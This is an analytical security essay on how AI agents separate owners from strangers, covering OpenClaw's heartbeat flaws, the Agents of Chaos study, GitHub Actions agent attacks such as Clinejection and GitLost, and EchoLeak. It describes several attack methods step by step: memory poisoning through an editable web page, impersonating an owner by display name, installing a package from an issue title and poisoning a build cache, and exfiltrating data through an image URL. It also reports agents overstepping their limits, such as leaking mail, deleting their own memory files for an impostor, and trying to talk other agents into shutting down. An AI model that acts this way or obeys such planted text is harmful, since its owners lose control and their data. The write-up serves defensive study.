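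GitLab's *GHSA-g5cg-8x5w-7jpm* (2026) dates the first heartbeat advisory to 2 April. Averlon's *GHSA-g5cg-8x5w-7jpm* rates it critical and dates the fix to 31 March, in version 2026.3.31. This fix introduced the rule of dropping owner status. The security company Miggo analysed the change in its *GHSA-g5cg-8x5w-7jpm*. When a finished command had triggered the heartbeat, the function that started the run now attached a flag called `ForceSenderIsOwnerFalse`. The function that checks permissions then set `senderIsOwner` to false, whatever the session's status was.

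The rule covered only finished commands that the code recognised. It missed commands that ran in the background on the gateway's own computer, because their completion texts had a different format. OSV's *GHSA-g375-h3v6-4873* (2026), published on 17 April, lists versions from 2026.3.31 up to but not including 2026.4.10 as affected. The flaw, CVE-2026-43578, had therefore existed since the rule was introduced. The fix added the missing formats and tests for them.

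Whether a run kept owner status could depend on the wording of a queued event. In one test in OpenClaw (2026), a webhook wakes the agent while the queue contains a text beginning "exec finished". No field identifies the event as a finished command, but the heartbeat code treats it as one and drops owner status. A run could therefore keep owner status if the text had the same meaning but an unfamiliar opening, which appears to have happened with local commands.

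Webhook events caused the next gap. Until version 2026.4.8, the gateway put the text of a webhook wake call in the part of the prompt reserved for trusted system messages, according to GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026). The fix treated this text as an untrusted event. But the heartbeat rule did not yet check for untrusted webhook events, so a run could read text labelled untrusted and still have owner status. CIRCL's *GHSA-G2HM-779G-VM32* (2026) lists versions from 2026.4.7 up to but not including 2026.4.14 as affected by this flaw, CVE-2026-43566. The starting version suggests the gap opened when the new label was introduced, although the advisory doesn't give a cause.

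The table shows what happened to owner status when each kind of event was waiting in the main session.

| Version | Command completions the first fix recognised | Local background commands | Webhook wake calls with outside text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026.3.28 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 2026.3.31 | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| 2026.4.10 | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
| 2026.4.14 | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

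The project rated the last two gaps as moderate. OSV's *CVE-2026-43578* (2026) and *CVE-2026-43566* (2026) show that VulnCheck, which assigned their CVE numbers, scored both at 9.1 out of 10, or critical. The project assumed that the attacker already has some access and cannot obtain confidential data, while VulnCheck assumed no prior access and a serious loss of confidentiality. VulnCheck's assumption about access seems more realistic for webhooks. A stranger who opens an issue on a public GitHub repository needs no account on the gateway, because GitHub's own authorised call delivers the text.

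### A low-water mark for some events

Since the April fixes, the heartbeat has followed part of Biba's low-water-mark policy. The full policy would lower the run's level whenever the model read something untrusted, but the heartbeat rule checks only the events waiting when the run starts. If one of them is a finished command or carries an untrusted label, the run loses owner status. Otherwise the run keeps that status, even if the model reads other untrusted content.

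The tests include a sensible exception for owners who choose to run each heartbeat in a fresh session with no conversation history. An untrusted event waiting in the main session then does not cause a downgrade, because its text never enters the fresh session. A low-water mark would give the same result.

An example shows the difference from the full policy. A stranger opens a GitHub issue, and a webhook adds its title to the queue. The heartbeat runs without owner status, so the model cannot call `cron`, and it tells the owner about the issue. When the owner replies, "Deal with it," the new turn has owner status, even though the model's history contains its own report, which the stranger's text helped to shape. Under the low-water mark, the session would still be at the stranger's level.

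If no events are waiting and the model opens a web page during the heartbeat, the page does not change the run's status, because the rule has already set it. OpenClaw would need to recheck the status after each tool result to account for the page.

Dropping owner status removes the owner-only tools and commands, but not the shell. If the heartbeat runs with the default tools, a hostile event could still lead the model to run a command on the owner's computer, but the downgrade would prevent it from creating a scheduled job through `cron`.

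### Why the list fails open

The standard catalogue of software weaknesses has a class called "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs", which covers both CVE-2026-43578 and CVE-2026-43566. The rule removed a run's owner status only for events on a list, so an event missing from the list left the run's privileges in place. Whenever the developers added a kind of event or reworded an existing one, they had to remember to update a security check elsewhere in the code.

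The webhook fix improved on this by using a general label, so the rule no longer needs to recognise every source of untrusted text by name. But Miggo's analysis shows that the check still fails open. It looks for events where `event.trusted === false`, but an unset value in JavaScript is `undefined`, which does not equal `false`. An event without a label is therefore treated as trusted unless another part of the rule catches it.

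A second check looks for the prefix that the gateway puts on untrusted system text and drops owner status if it finds one. This catches labelled events that the first check misses, but not events that the gateway never labelled, because those have no prefix either.

To fail closed, the rule would keep owner status only if every event had an explicit `trusted: true`. If a programmer forgets a label under that rule, a legitimate reminder may lose access to `cron`, but the owner will notice and someone will probably report it. With a rule that fails open, everything appears to work, so the same mistake may go unnoticed until a researcher or an attacker finds it.

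Failing closed would break some useful jobs on a personal agent, because many existing events would have no label on the day of the change. Owners would see no reason for the failures, and some might respond by marking everything as trusted, which would be worse than having no rule. But only a few tools depend on owner status, so the number of broken jobs would probably be small. Failing closed seems worth the inconvenience when a heartbeat event has no label.

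Even a check that fails closed depends on correct labels. If the code that receives webhooks marks a stranger's text as trusted, the run keeps its privileges under either version. The developers were still working on this in May, when the release notes for OpenClaw 2026.5.12-beta.5 listed a change to validate the provenance of command events from nodes, the other devices connected to a gateway.

### After the heartbeat

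OpenClaw later phased out the heartbeat as a separate mechanism. By October, according to its documentation, the gateway was sending events through the ordinary reply queue when a background command finished on its own computer or a webhook made an immediate wake call. These events return to the session they belong to and use its current permissions. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes the next change, which made regular checks ordinary automation jobs that the owner can edit or delete.

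This removes one cause of the earlier problem, because timers, command output and webhook calls no longer share one kind of run. But it doesn't determine which permissions a follow-up should have when its text comes from a stranger. According to the migration guide, a follow-up keeps its original conversation and "current authority". The guide doesn't mention the owner downgrade. If "current authority" means the session's usual permissions, the new design could have the same flaw unless the gateway also lowers those permissions for untrusted text.

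Proactive check, the default job that replaced the heartbeat, still runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation. Its trigger is now easier to identify because it is a timer the owner can inspect, but the conversation it reads can still include anything that earlier turns brought in.

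## When the model itself must tell owner from stranger: the Agents of Chaos experiment

OpenClaw's code reserves only a few tools for the owner, so if other people can message an agent that has a shell and a mailbox, the language model often has to decide whose requests to carry out. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February probing six such agents.

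Each agent had its own virtual machine and email account, and shared a Discord chat server with its owner and other people. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had unrestricted shell access, and some had administrator rights. They could rewrite any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions.

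When someone first starts an OpenClaw agent, OpenClaw collects basic facts about the user in a setup conversation. It saves these in text files and adds them to the model's input on every turn. The model therefore had a written statement of who its owner was, but no reliable way to verify that a speaker was that person.

This setup went against OpenClaw's security advice, which is to keep untrusted people from messaging the agent at all. The experiment therefore tested the models' judgement without most of the access controls. It provides little evidence of how a well-configured OpenClaw agent would have done.

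### Requests that looked ordinary

One researcher, who owned neither agent, asked Mira and Doug to list directories, transfer files and show what the files contained. The agents did most of this without involving their owner, even when the request had no clear purpose.

Ash gave away more to another researcher, who complained that it had lost some emails, accused it of not respecting privacy and said that time was running out. When the researcher then asked for a table of all messages since the previous day, Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, and later the text of nine emails unrelated to the researcher. Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number that the team had planted in an email, but when asked for the entire email instead, it disclosed all of it, including the number.

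An approval step protects an agent's owner only if the agent asks the owner for approval, and Ash sometimes asked someone else. A non-owner wanted it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, so it proposed resetting its local mail setup, asked the same non-owner to confirm, and went ahead. Ash's owner, Chris, had to reinstall the mail software, and the email was still in the account on the provider's server.

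### The same person in another channel

In one Discord channel, Ash had begun to refuse a non-owner's requests for sensitive information and to refer them to Chris. The non-owner changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again. Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID had not changed, and refused.

The non-owner then opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation from that channel, and it accepted the name. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. The impostor also renamed the agent and reassigned administrative access. In a later test, a researcher used the same trick to make Ash email a fabricated accusation to its full mailing list.

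Ash was already suspicious in the first channel, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would have checked the ID of a polite stranger there. But the impostor's ID was the same in both channels and differed from Chris's, so code that compared the two would have refused both times, regardless of the conversation. OpenClaw can make this check with its owner list if the list contains permanent IDs.

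### A constitution that a stranger could edit

Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. The text was on a web page the researcher could edit, and Ash saved the link in its memory file. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and it sent Flux six emails trying to do so. The researcher also added a list of banned members and asked Ash to enforce it, and Ash removed people from the server. Ash also shared the link with other agents without being asked.

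Ash refused to follow the holiday rules about half the time. This gave little protection because the researcher could read each refusal, reword the rules and try again without penalty, and Ash eventually complied in every case.

This is a form of memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants something the agent will reuse in later sessions. An ID check would have stopped these attacks, because a non-owner was asking Ash to act on the constitution. It would not have helped if Chris, the real owner, had asked Ash to moderate the server by the constitution's rules, because a stranger would still have written them. Labelling the link when Ash saved it would not be enough either, unless the label also applied to later changes to the page.

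### What the agents refused

The agents did better against obvious attacks. One researcher tried an encoded message in a fake system broadcast, instructions inside an image, invented settings and false authority tags, and the agent rejected them all. Ash refused to forge an email's sender, however the researcher framed the request. Jarvis refused to alter messages stored on the mail server, although it had already disclosed their contents.

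Doug and Mira rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. They then asked for confirmation through the owner's Discord account, one of those the email said the impostor controlled, and accepted the answer. They reached the right conclusion, but an impostor would have given the same answer.

The agents in these cases seem to have responded more to whether a request looked harmful than to whether the person had the right to make it, and I would not conclude more than that from them.

 

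Shapira and colleagues set out only to show that an attack is possible in this setup, and one success is enough to prove that. The cases don't give a failure rate, because the researchers chose what to try, changed tactics along the way and did not record every failed attempt. The cases also don't allow a fair comparison of the models. The worst takeovers involved Ash, which ran Kimi K2.5, but Ash was also targeted in more case studies than any other agent. Even agents running the same model behaved differently. When one researcher asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied.

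Shapira and colleagues also argue that prompt injection is a structural feature of these systems, not a fixable bug. The cases are consistent with that view but can't establish it, because a later model might refuse everything these agents accepted.

### Training a model to rank instructions

In 2024 OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, a method for training models to rank messages by role. To create training examples, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into separate instructions and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. The model learned to follow all of them when they were compatible, and to respond as if a lower-level instruction were absent when it conflicted with a higher one. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks much better, including some unlike those it had trained on.

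The method has improved since. After OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini on IH-Challenge, a newer set of conflicts, its score on conflicts between system and user messages rose from 0.84 to 0.95, but its score on those between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86.

However, the hierarchy ranks roles, and in a group chat the owner's messages and a stranger's usually both have the user role. A developer can name the owner in the system message, but the model still has to match that name to a speaker, which Ash failed to do. The hierarchy is more useful for text like the constitution, which reaches the model as tool output and so has the lowest rank.

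### How often injections succeed

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran the 272,000-attack contest that OpenClaw's documentation cites, and reported it in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The 464 participants attacked 13 models by writing text into one slot in an email, file or web page. They could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to make the model take, which is more than most real attackers know. But they had only one turn to succeed.

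The 0.5 percent success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 is based on every attempt, including early drafts and beginners' efforts. Participants broke the model in 13 of 37 scenarios over about 12,000 attempts. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

OpenClaw notes that more capable models within a family were more robust. Across all the models, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3), so a more capable model is not necessarily safer. The most successful tactic was to imitate the model's own reasoning, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify roles largely by style.

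OpenClaw says that attackers who adapt to a defense succeed over 80 percent of the time, but it names no source. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports even higher rates, with attacks succeeding more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defenses tested, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero. One defense, Spotlighting, uses delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text, much like OpenClaw's wrapper, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against these two, but an automated search that adapted to them succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.

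Newer models do better, though unevenly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's August tests, indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77 percent of the time and direct ones about 0.05 percent. The two tests used different attacks, so the route may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as the company's most robust to that point on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Both companies have since released newer models.

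### Authority that depends on the matter

Even a model that always knew who was speaking would need to know what that person may decide. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, consider an assistant in a team chat that has promised Alice to book a room once an agenda is final. A colleague then tells it not to bother. For a promise c owed to a person y, they define the set of people who may release the assistant from it as

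St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c} ∪ {z : the operator's policy lets z release c}.

Alice's manager is not in this set by default, but a junior colleague is if Alice has named them. The same colleague may be in the set for one promise but not for another, so a single ranking of people can't determine who belongs in it.

Wei and colleagues tested six models on 1,080 scripted conversations each. Without a written policy, gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83 percent of runs when a colleague cancelled it directly, and in every run when the manager did. It also dropped 17 percent of promises that nobody had cancelled, so obedience doesn't explain every dropped promise. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, tended to make the opposite mistake. When the person owed the promise cancelled it directly, the model acknowledged the cancellation but still carried out the promise in 69 percent of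 runs.

A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel largely fixed the first problem. It cut gpt-6.1-sol's rate of unauthorised releases from 28 to 1 percent, counting hints and automated notices as well as direct cancellations. The smaller models still failed to keep track of cancellations, so the researchers had the models keep a ledger of each promise, whom they owed it to and whether it still stood. Without the policy, the models often recorded a colleague's unauthorised cancellation as valid. With both the policy and the ledger, gpt-6-luna handled 83 percent of cases correctly, up from 49 percent with the policy alone.

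The speakers in this study are honest colleagues in scripted English conversations, so the results don't show how well the policy or the ledger would work against someone trying to deceive the assistant.

The right to receive information varies similarly. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) gave models private facts about an employee and had them answer a workplace question on that person's behalf. GPT-5.5 leaked private information in 14 percent of cases when only one colleague would read the answer, and in 27 percent when the whole group would. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate rose from 10 to 23 percent. In both settings, the instructions specified who should not receive the information.

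### What to leave to the model

The case for relying on better models is that many of these decisions require judgement. Whether "looks like we won't need a room after all" cancels a promise depends on who said it and what came before, and a fixed rule would often get it wrong. A policy engine also can't stop an agent from forgetting or abandoning a task, because it can only block tool calls the agent makes. Models are improving at this kind of judgement, and a better model needs no extra configuration from the owner.

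Code can identify the owner by the permanent ID that Discord supplies, applying the same check in every channel, however urgent or friendly the message is. A better model might make this check more often, but there is little reason to leave it to the model. The table shows how much the check would help if only the owner could use the shell, mail and moderation tools.

| Situation | Result of an ID check | What else the agent needs |
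|---|---|---|
| A non-owner asks for files or emails | Blocked | Nothing |
| An impostor uses the owner's name in a new channel | Blocked | Nothing |
| A non-owner asks the agent to enforce the edited constitution | Blocked | Nothing |
| The owner asks the agent to enforce it | Allowed | Limits based on who could edit the text, or a model that resists it |
| A colleague cancels a promise made to Alice | Undecided | A record of whom the promise is owed to, and a rule for releasing it |
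| The owner asks a question in a group chat | Allowed | Private data kept out of the group session, or a model that withholds it |

OpenClaw already does part of what the last row requires by loading the agent's curated long-term memory only in private sessions. In other sessions, the agent can't leak what it hasn't read, but it is also less useful. For example, if it doesn't know about the owner's health condition, it may agree to extra shifts on their behalf.

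When the owner asks the agent to act on a stranger's text, an ID check can't help, which leaves either the model's resistance or limits on what the agent may do after reading that text. OpenClaw calls model choice the "first and cheapest layer" and recommends hard limits wherever the owner could not accept the damage. That seems right, because at a success rate of 3.77 percent, a few dozen emails might be enough for one attack to succeed. An owner might accept that risk for an agent that only drafts replies, but not for one that can forward password resets.

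## Coding agents started by issues and pull requests on GitHub

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories. On most public repositories, anyone with an account can open an issue to report a bug or comment on someone else's issue. They can also copy the repository (a fork), change the code in the copy and offer the change back as a pull request, which the project's maintainers may merge. Any of these events can trigger GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, to run a list of steps called a workflow on a temporary virtual machine. One of those steps may run an AI agent that labels the issue, answers a question or writes a fix.

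A workflow run is the session here, and the project is the owner. Each run gets a token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, that lets it read or change the repository within limits set in the workflow file. It may also get secrets the maintainers have stored, such as credentials for publishing a release. As with OpenClaw's webhooks, the maintainers choose these privileges in advance, and a stranger may write the text that arrives with the event.

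### A stranger's code with the repository's token

The problem predates language models. When a pull request from a fork triggers a workflow through the ordinary `pull_request` event, GitHub gives the run a read-only token and withholds the repository's secrets, because the run will probably test code that a stranger wrote. But a run with a read-only token can't label the pull request, so GitHub offers a second trigger, `pull_request_target`, for tasks like that. Runs started this way get the repository's own token and secrets. They take their steps from the project's workflow file, so the stranger can't change those steps.

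This is safe as long as no step executes anything from the pull request. But some maintainers wanted to test outside contributions with the secrets available, so they added a step that downloaded the stranger's code and ran it. The stranger's install script could then change the repository or copy its secrets. According to Khan, in *Copilot or Coconspirator*, GitHub has narrowed the trigger so that since 8 December 2025 it has used only the workflow file on the project's default branch, and an unsafe version on another branch no longer matters.

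With ordinary programs, a privileged run may read a stranger's contribution but must not execute it, and a reviewer can find the line in the workflow file that breaks this rule. There is no such line for an agent with a shell, because the agent may run a command in response to text in an issue.

### Checking who started the run

Some coding agents check the actor, the account that triggered them. Anthropic's Claude Code Action runs Claude Code inside a GitHub workflow. By default, it starts only for users with write access to the repository and ignores bots, according to its security documentation. OpenAI's action for its Codex agent also requires write access by default.

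Maintainers can relax the check in Anthropic's action with the `allowed_non_write_users` setting, where an asterisk admits everyone. The documentation calls the setting risky and reserves it for workflows with very few permissions, such as one that can only label issues. But Tenki, a company that sells a code reviewer, points out that Anthropic's example of an issue-triage workflow used the asterisk, and that other projects copied it. In February 2026, *Add non-write users check workflow* (OctavianGuzu, 2026) added an automatic comment requesting a security review whenever a pull request introduces or changes the setting.

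Projects had an understandable reason to use it for triage, which means sorting incoming reports. On a popular project, many reports come from people without write access, and an agent that starts only for maintainers would miss them.

### PromptPwnd

The security company Aikido found several projects that had combined an open trigger with valuable credentials, and named the pattern PromptPwnd. *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) reported it on 4 December 2025. The most detailed case in Aikido's own account, *PromptPwnd* (Daelman), is the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent.

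Google's workflow put the title and body of each issue into a Gemini model's prompt and asked the model to triage it, so anyone who could file an issue could add text to the prompt. The run held a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests, but the model could use only four shell commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. In Aikido's test, a fake bug report got the model to edit the issue and write credentials into its body, where anyone could have read them if the repository was public.

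The developers had sensibly passed the issue's text through environment variables. This stops the shell from executing the text, much as a parameterised query protects a database, but the model still received it.

Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report. Daelman counts at least five Fortune 500 companies with the same pattern but doesn't name them. Daelman also calls the work the first confirmed real-world demonstration of its kind. Aikido attacked a private copy of Google's workflow using test credentials, though, and Daelman describes no theft from Google.

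Daelman also tested Claude Code Action with the asterisk set. An attacker who could trigger the run could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token, even if the workflow left the issue out of the prompt and Claude fetched it with its own tools.

### Cline's triage agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a triage workflow that ran Claude Code Action on every new issue, with the asterisk set. The agent could run any shell command, edit files and fetch web pages.

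*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how the workflow put the issue's title directly into the prompt. A suitably worded title could get Claude to install a package the attacker chose, and the package's install script ran before the model could inspect it. The attack worked every time Khan tried it on a copy of the repository, though Khan doesn't say how many attempts there were. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted nearly all attacks in the contest that OpenClaw cites. Installing a package is ordinary work for a coding agent, so the model probably had little reason to refuse.

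The maintainers had restricted the agent's GitHub token, and the only secret the agent could access directly was the API key for Claude. But GitHub Actions keeps a cache so that workflows don't have to download the same packages each time, and any run on the default branch can write to it. Cline's nightly release workflow, which held the publishing tokens, took packages from that cache. An attacker could use the triage run to put altered packages in the cache, then steal the tokens when the nightly release loaded them. The stolen tokens would also work for Cline's regular releases, because the extension marketplaces tie a token to the publisher, and on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, the nightly and regular versions were the same package.

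In Biba's terms, a run that anyone could steer was at level 0, and the nightly release, which used the same cache, needed the highest level. Under the low-water mark policy, loading the cached packages would have lowered the release run to level 0 and stopped it from publishing. An actor check on the release would have passed, because a timer had started it.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, tried to reach Cline three more times and published on 9 February. Cline removed the triage workflow that day. By then someone else had probably exploited the flaw. Khan had noticed suspicious failures in the nightly release between 31 January and 3 February. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, concludes that the attacker had found Khan's public test before Khan published the flaw.

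On 10 February an anonymous sender told Khan that they had working credentials. Cline replied that it had revoked every token, but it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the stolen one active. A week later, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, as OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token.

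Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) stresses that the release delivered no malicious code. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), also considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start its gateway. Users were lucky, since the intruder could have used the same token to publish malware.

Cline also stopped its publishing workflows from using the cache. This fix is more durable because it removes the path from any compromised run to the release, whether or not the run involves an agent.

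### When a maintainer starts the run

The default actor check would have prevented a stranger's issue from starting Cline's agent, but such an issue can still get into a run that a maintainer starts. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) demonstrates this with GitHub's Copilot agent. A stranger files an issue, a maintainer assigns it to Copilot, and Copilot inserts a backdoor into the project. The check correctly passes, because the actor is a real maintainer who meant to start the run.

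Reading the issue before assigning it may not help the maintainer. In the Copilot attack that Khan describes, a stranger files a harmless issue, waits for the maintainer to assign it and immediately replaces the text, so the agent reads a version that the maintainer never approved. Claude Code Action guards against this for comments by leaving out those posted after the triggering event. Sood, in *Claude Code Action Bug*, found that version 1.0.185 applied this time limit to one event and the permission check to another, so comments posted after the checked event could still reach the agent.

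Even a correct time limit admits comments that strangers posted before the agent was invoked. If a maintainer asks the agent on Tuesday to fix the bug in an issue with forty comments, a stranger's comment from Monday falls within the limit. The maintainer's request doesn't necessarily endorse the whole thread, because people skim long threads, and GitHub's pages don't display HTML comments, which may still be in the text that the model receives. The actor check establishes who asked for the fix, but not who wrote the comments. This is the ring policy, as in OpenClaw's group chats, except that here the agent can change software that other people install.

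### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub (2026) released Agentic Workflows as a public preview on 11 June 2026. GitHub designed the product on the assumption that hostile text may take over the agent. A maintainer describes the job in plain language in a Markdown file with a settings header, and a compiler turns the file into a standard workflow. Before the agent starts, the workflow checks the role of the user who triggered it. It also ignores pull requests from forks unless the maintainer allows them, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*.

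According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the agent then runs in a container with a read-only token and a firewall that limits it to approved internet domains. It can't post a comment or open a pull request itself. It can only save a request to do so, which the run passes to a second job. There, a second agent with the same AI engine but a security-focused prompt checks the saved requests and any code changes for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds any, the workflow stops. Otherwise, separate jobs carry out the requests, each with only the write permission it needs.

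The maintainer lists the permitted kinds of request, which GitHub calls safe outputs, in the header. An agent that may only add labels can't open a pull request, even if it tries to follow instructions in an issue to do so. But the protection depends on what the list permits. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that some configurations let a workflow publish text or even merge a pull request without human review.

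In July 2026 the security company Noma demonstrated GitLost, an attack that leaked the contents of a private file through a single permitted comment. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue. According to MCP Directory's *GitLost*, the issue looked like a routine list of questions, ending with a request for the contents of a file in a private repository. The agent read the file and answered in a public comment, and the second agent didn't stop it. Noma says the word "Additionally" before the request got it past the safeguards, but one public example is weak evidence for such a specific cause.

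Several developers objected that the researchers had created the danger by supplying a token that could read their private repositories, against GitHub's advice. The objection is fair, since a workflow limited to its own public repository would have had nothing private to leak. But the attack also identified a real gap in the safe-output rules, which checked that the agent was allowed to post a comment but not whether the comment contained text from a private source. An earlier attack through GitHub's MCP server followed the same pattern. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, acknowledges that the system records which data came from private repositories but doesn't yet use those confidentiality labels to block leaks.

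### One public issue under the integrity levels

Agentic Workflows enforce integrity labels, which depend mainly on an author's relationship to the repository. GitHub defines five integrity levels in its reference on integrity filtering.

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Items by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests that don't come from forks; trusted bots; everything in a private repository |
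| `unapproved` | Items by contributors and first-time contributors |
| `none` | Everything else, including items by people with no relation to the project |
| `blocked` | Items by accounts that the maintainers have blocked |

The `min-integrity` setting fixes the lowest integrity level that a run may read. When the agent requests issues or comments from GitHub, a gateway removes anything below that level before the model receives the result. The default is `approved` for public repositories and no filter for private ones.

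This is Biba's strict integrity policy, so GitHub doesn't have to work out which later actions a hostile comment might have influenced.

Suppose a user who has never contributed to a project reports a crash and pastes in a long error log containing an instruction to weaken a security check. The maintainers have a triage agent with its minimum set to `unapproved` and a code-fixing agent with its minimum at the default, `approved`. Both agents accept the label `agent-approved` as an endorsement.

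| What happens | Level | Triage agent | Code-fixing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user opens the issue | Issue: `none` | Can't read it | Can't read it |
| A past contributor confirms the crash in a comment | Comment: `unapproved` | Can read the comment | Can't read the comment |
| A maintainer describes the bug in a separate issue | New issue: `approved` | Can read the new issue | Can read the new issue |
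| A maintainer adds `agent-approved` to the user's issue | User's issue: `approved` | Can read all of it | Can read all of it |

Describing the report in the maintainer's own words is safer than labelling the issue, because the agent can then fix the crash without seeing the log, whereas the label endorses the whole issue, including the instruction in the log. The reference also has no rule for withdrawing the endorsement if the user edits the issue afterwards, so the maintainer may face the same problem as with Copilot.

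A maintainer can also endorse an issue or comment with a thumbs-up, if the project has enabled this. The gateway counts reactions only from accounts at or above a set level. The reference describes no such check on who added a label, although triage agents often add labels. One of GitHub Next's sample configurations accepts a label named `triaged` as an endorsement. If the triage agent can apply that label, text in an issue might lead it to do so, and the code-fixing agent would then receive the issue as approved. Maintainers can prevent this by keeping endorsement labels off the list of labels that an agent may add.

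A workflow can also bypass the filter by inserting the text of the triggering issue into the prompt, because the gateway checks only what the agent fetches with its tools. GitHub first cleans that text by removing links to unapproved domains and converting HTML tags, among other things. None of these steps depends on who wrote the text, and a request in plain English would still reach the agent.

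### What the filter costs open-source projects

The user in this example had found a real bug, and neither agent could read the report until a maintainer intervened. GitHub's *Example*, a guide for open-source maintainers, recommends `unapproved` for triage. By the guide's own definitions, that level excludes people with no earlier relation to the project, who file many bug reports, so the guide is wrong to claim that the triage agent then sees all incoming content. To read those reports, the agent needs `none`, which the guide recommends only for workflows that make no direct changes on GitHub. Adding a label is a direct change, so the guidance, taken literally, leaves no setting at which an agent can both read a new user's report and label it.

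GitHub's developers ran into this in their own repository for Agentic Workflows. An automated summary, the *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026), lists 174 blocked items on 31 March and 265 on 1 April (DIFC stands for decentralized information flow control, the theory behind the filter). One triage workflow accounted for 54 percent of the blocked items and another for 18 percent. The agents kept trying to read the same reports from the community, and two issues came up in nearly every run of the Issue Monster and Auto-Triage workflows. The figures therefore count failed attempts, not separate reports, and are a better guide to wasted runs than to how many bugs went unread.

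A maintainer can let a report through with one click, but endorsing it carefully means reading it first, which is much of the work a triage agent is supposed to save. A project can also restrict issue creation to collaborators, which keeps hostile issues away from the agents but also blocks honest ones. In August 2026, GitHub extended permission to create issues under this restriction to people with the triage role (*Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions*, 2026).

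An author's standing also does not always show whether the text can be trusted. A newcomer may accurately report a serious flaw, and a maintainer may paste a stranger's log into a comment, where it counts as `approved`. GitHub Next concedes that comments from a compromised maintainer's account would also count as `approved`.

A project that depends on outside reports seems better off departing from GitHub's guidance and letting a triage agent read everything, provided the agent has no access to private data and can only choose from a fixed set of labels that trigger nothing else. A hostile issue could then cause the agent to mislabel it, which a maintainer can correct in seconds. The agent that writes code can stay at `approved` and work from descriptions that maintainers write themselves.

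## Outside text in the user's own session: EchoLeak and poisoned memory

Someone who asks an office assistant a question usually doesn't choose what it will read, unlike a maintainer who assigns an issue to a coding agent. Before answering an employee, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches their mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, then adds the most relevant results to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Mailboxes contain mail from strangers, so an ordinary question can bring a stranger's text into the employee's session.

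In 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, showed that an outsider could steal data this way. The team named the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

### One email and one ordinary question

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how EchoLeak worked. The attacker sends an employee an email from any outside address, and the employee doesn't have to click on anything in it. The attacker writes the email to match many common office topics, so when the employee later asks Copilot something about work, Copilot's search is likely to retrieve the email alongside the company's own documents.

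The model's input now contains the question, the private documents and the attacker's instructions to find the most sensitive information in the input and put it into the web address of an image. Copilot includes the image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically requests that address to load the image, and the request carries the information to the attacker's server.

Aim Labs got past three defenses that Microsoft had placed along this route. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, Copilot removed outside links from its answers, and the page loaded images only from approved domains. The classifier's task was the hardest, because the instructions in the email could pass for instructions to the employee, which are common in legitimate business mail.

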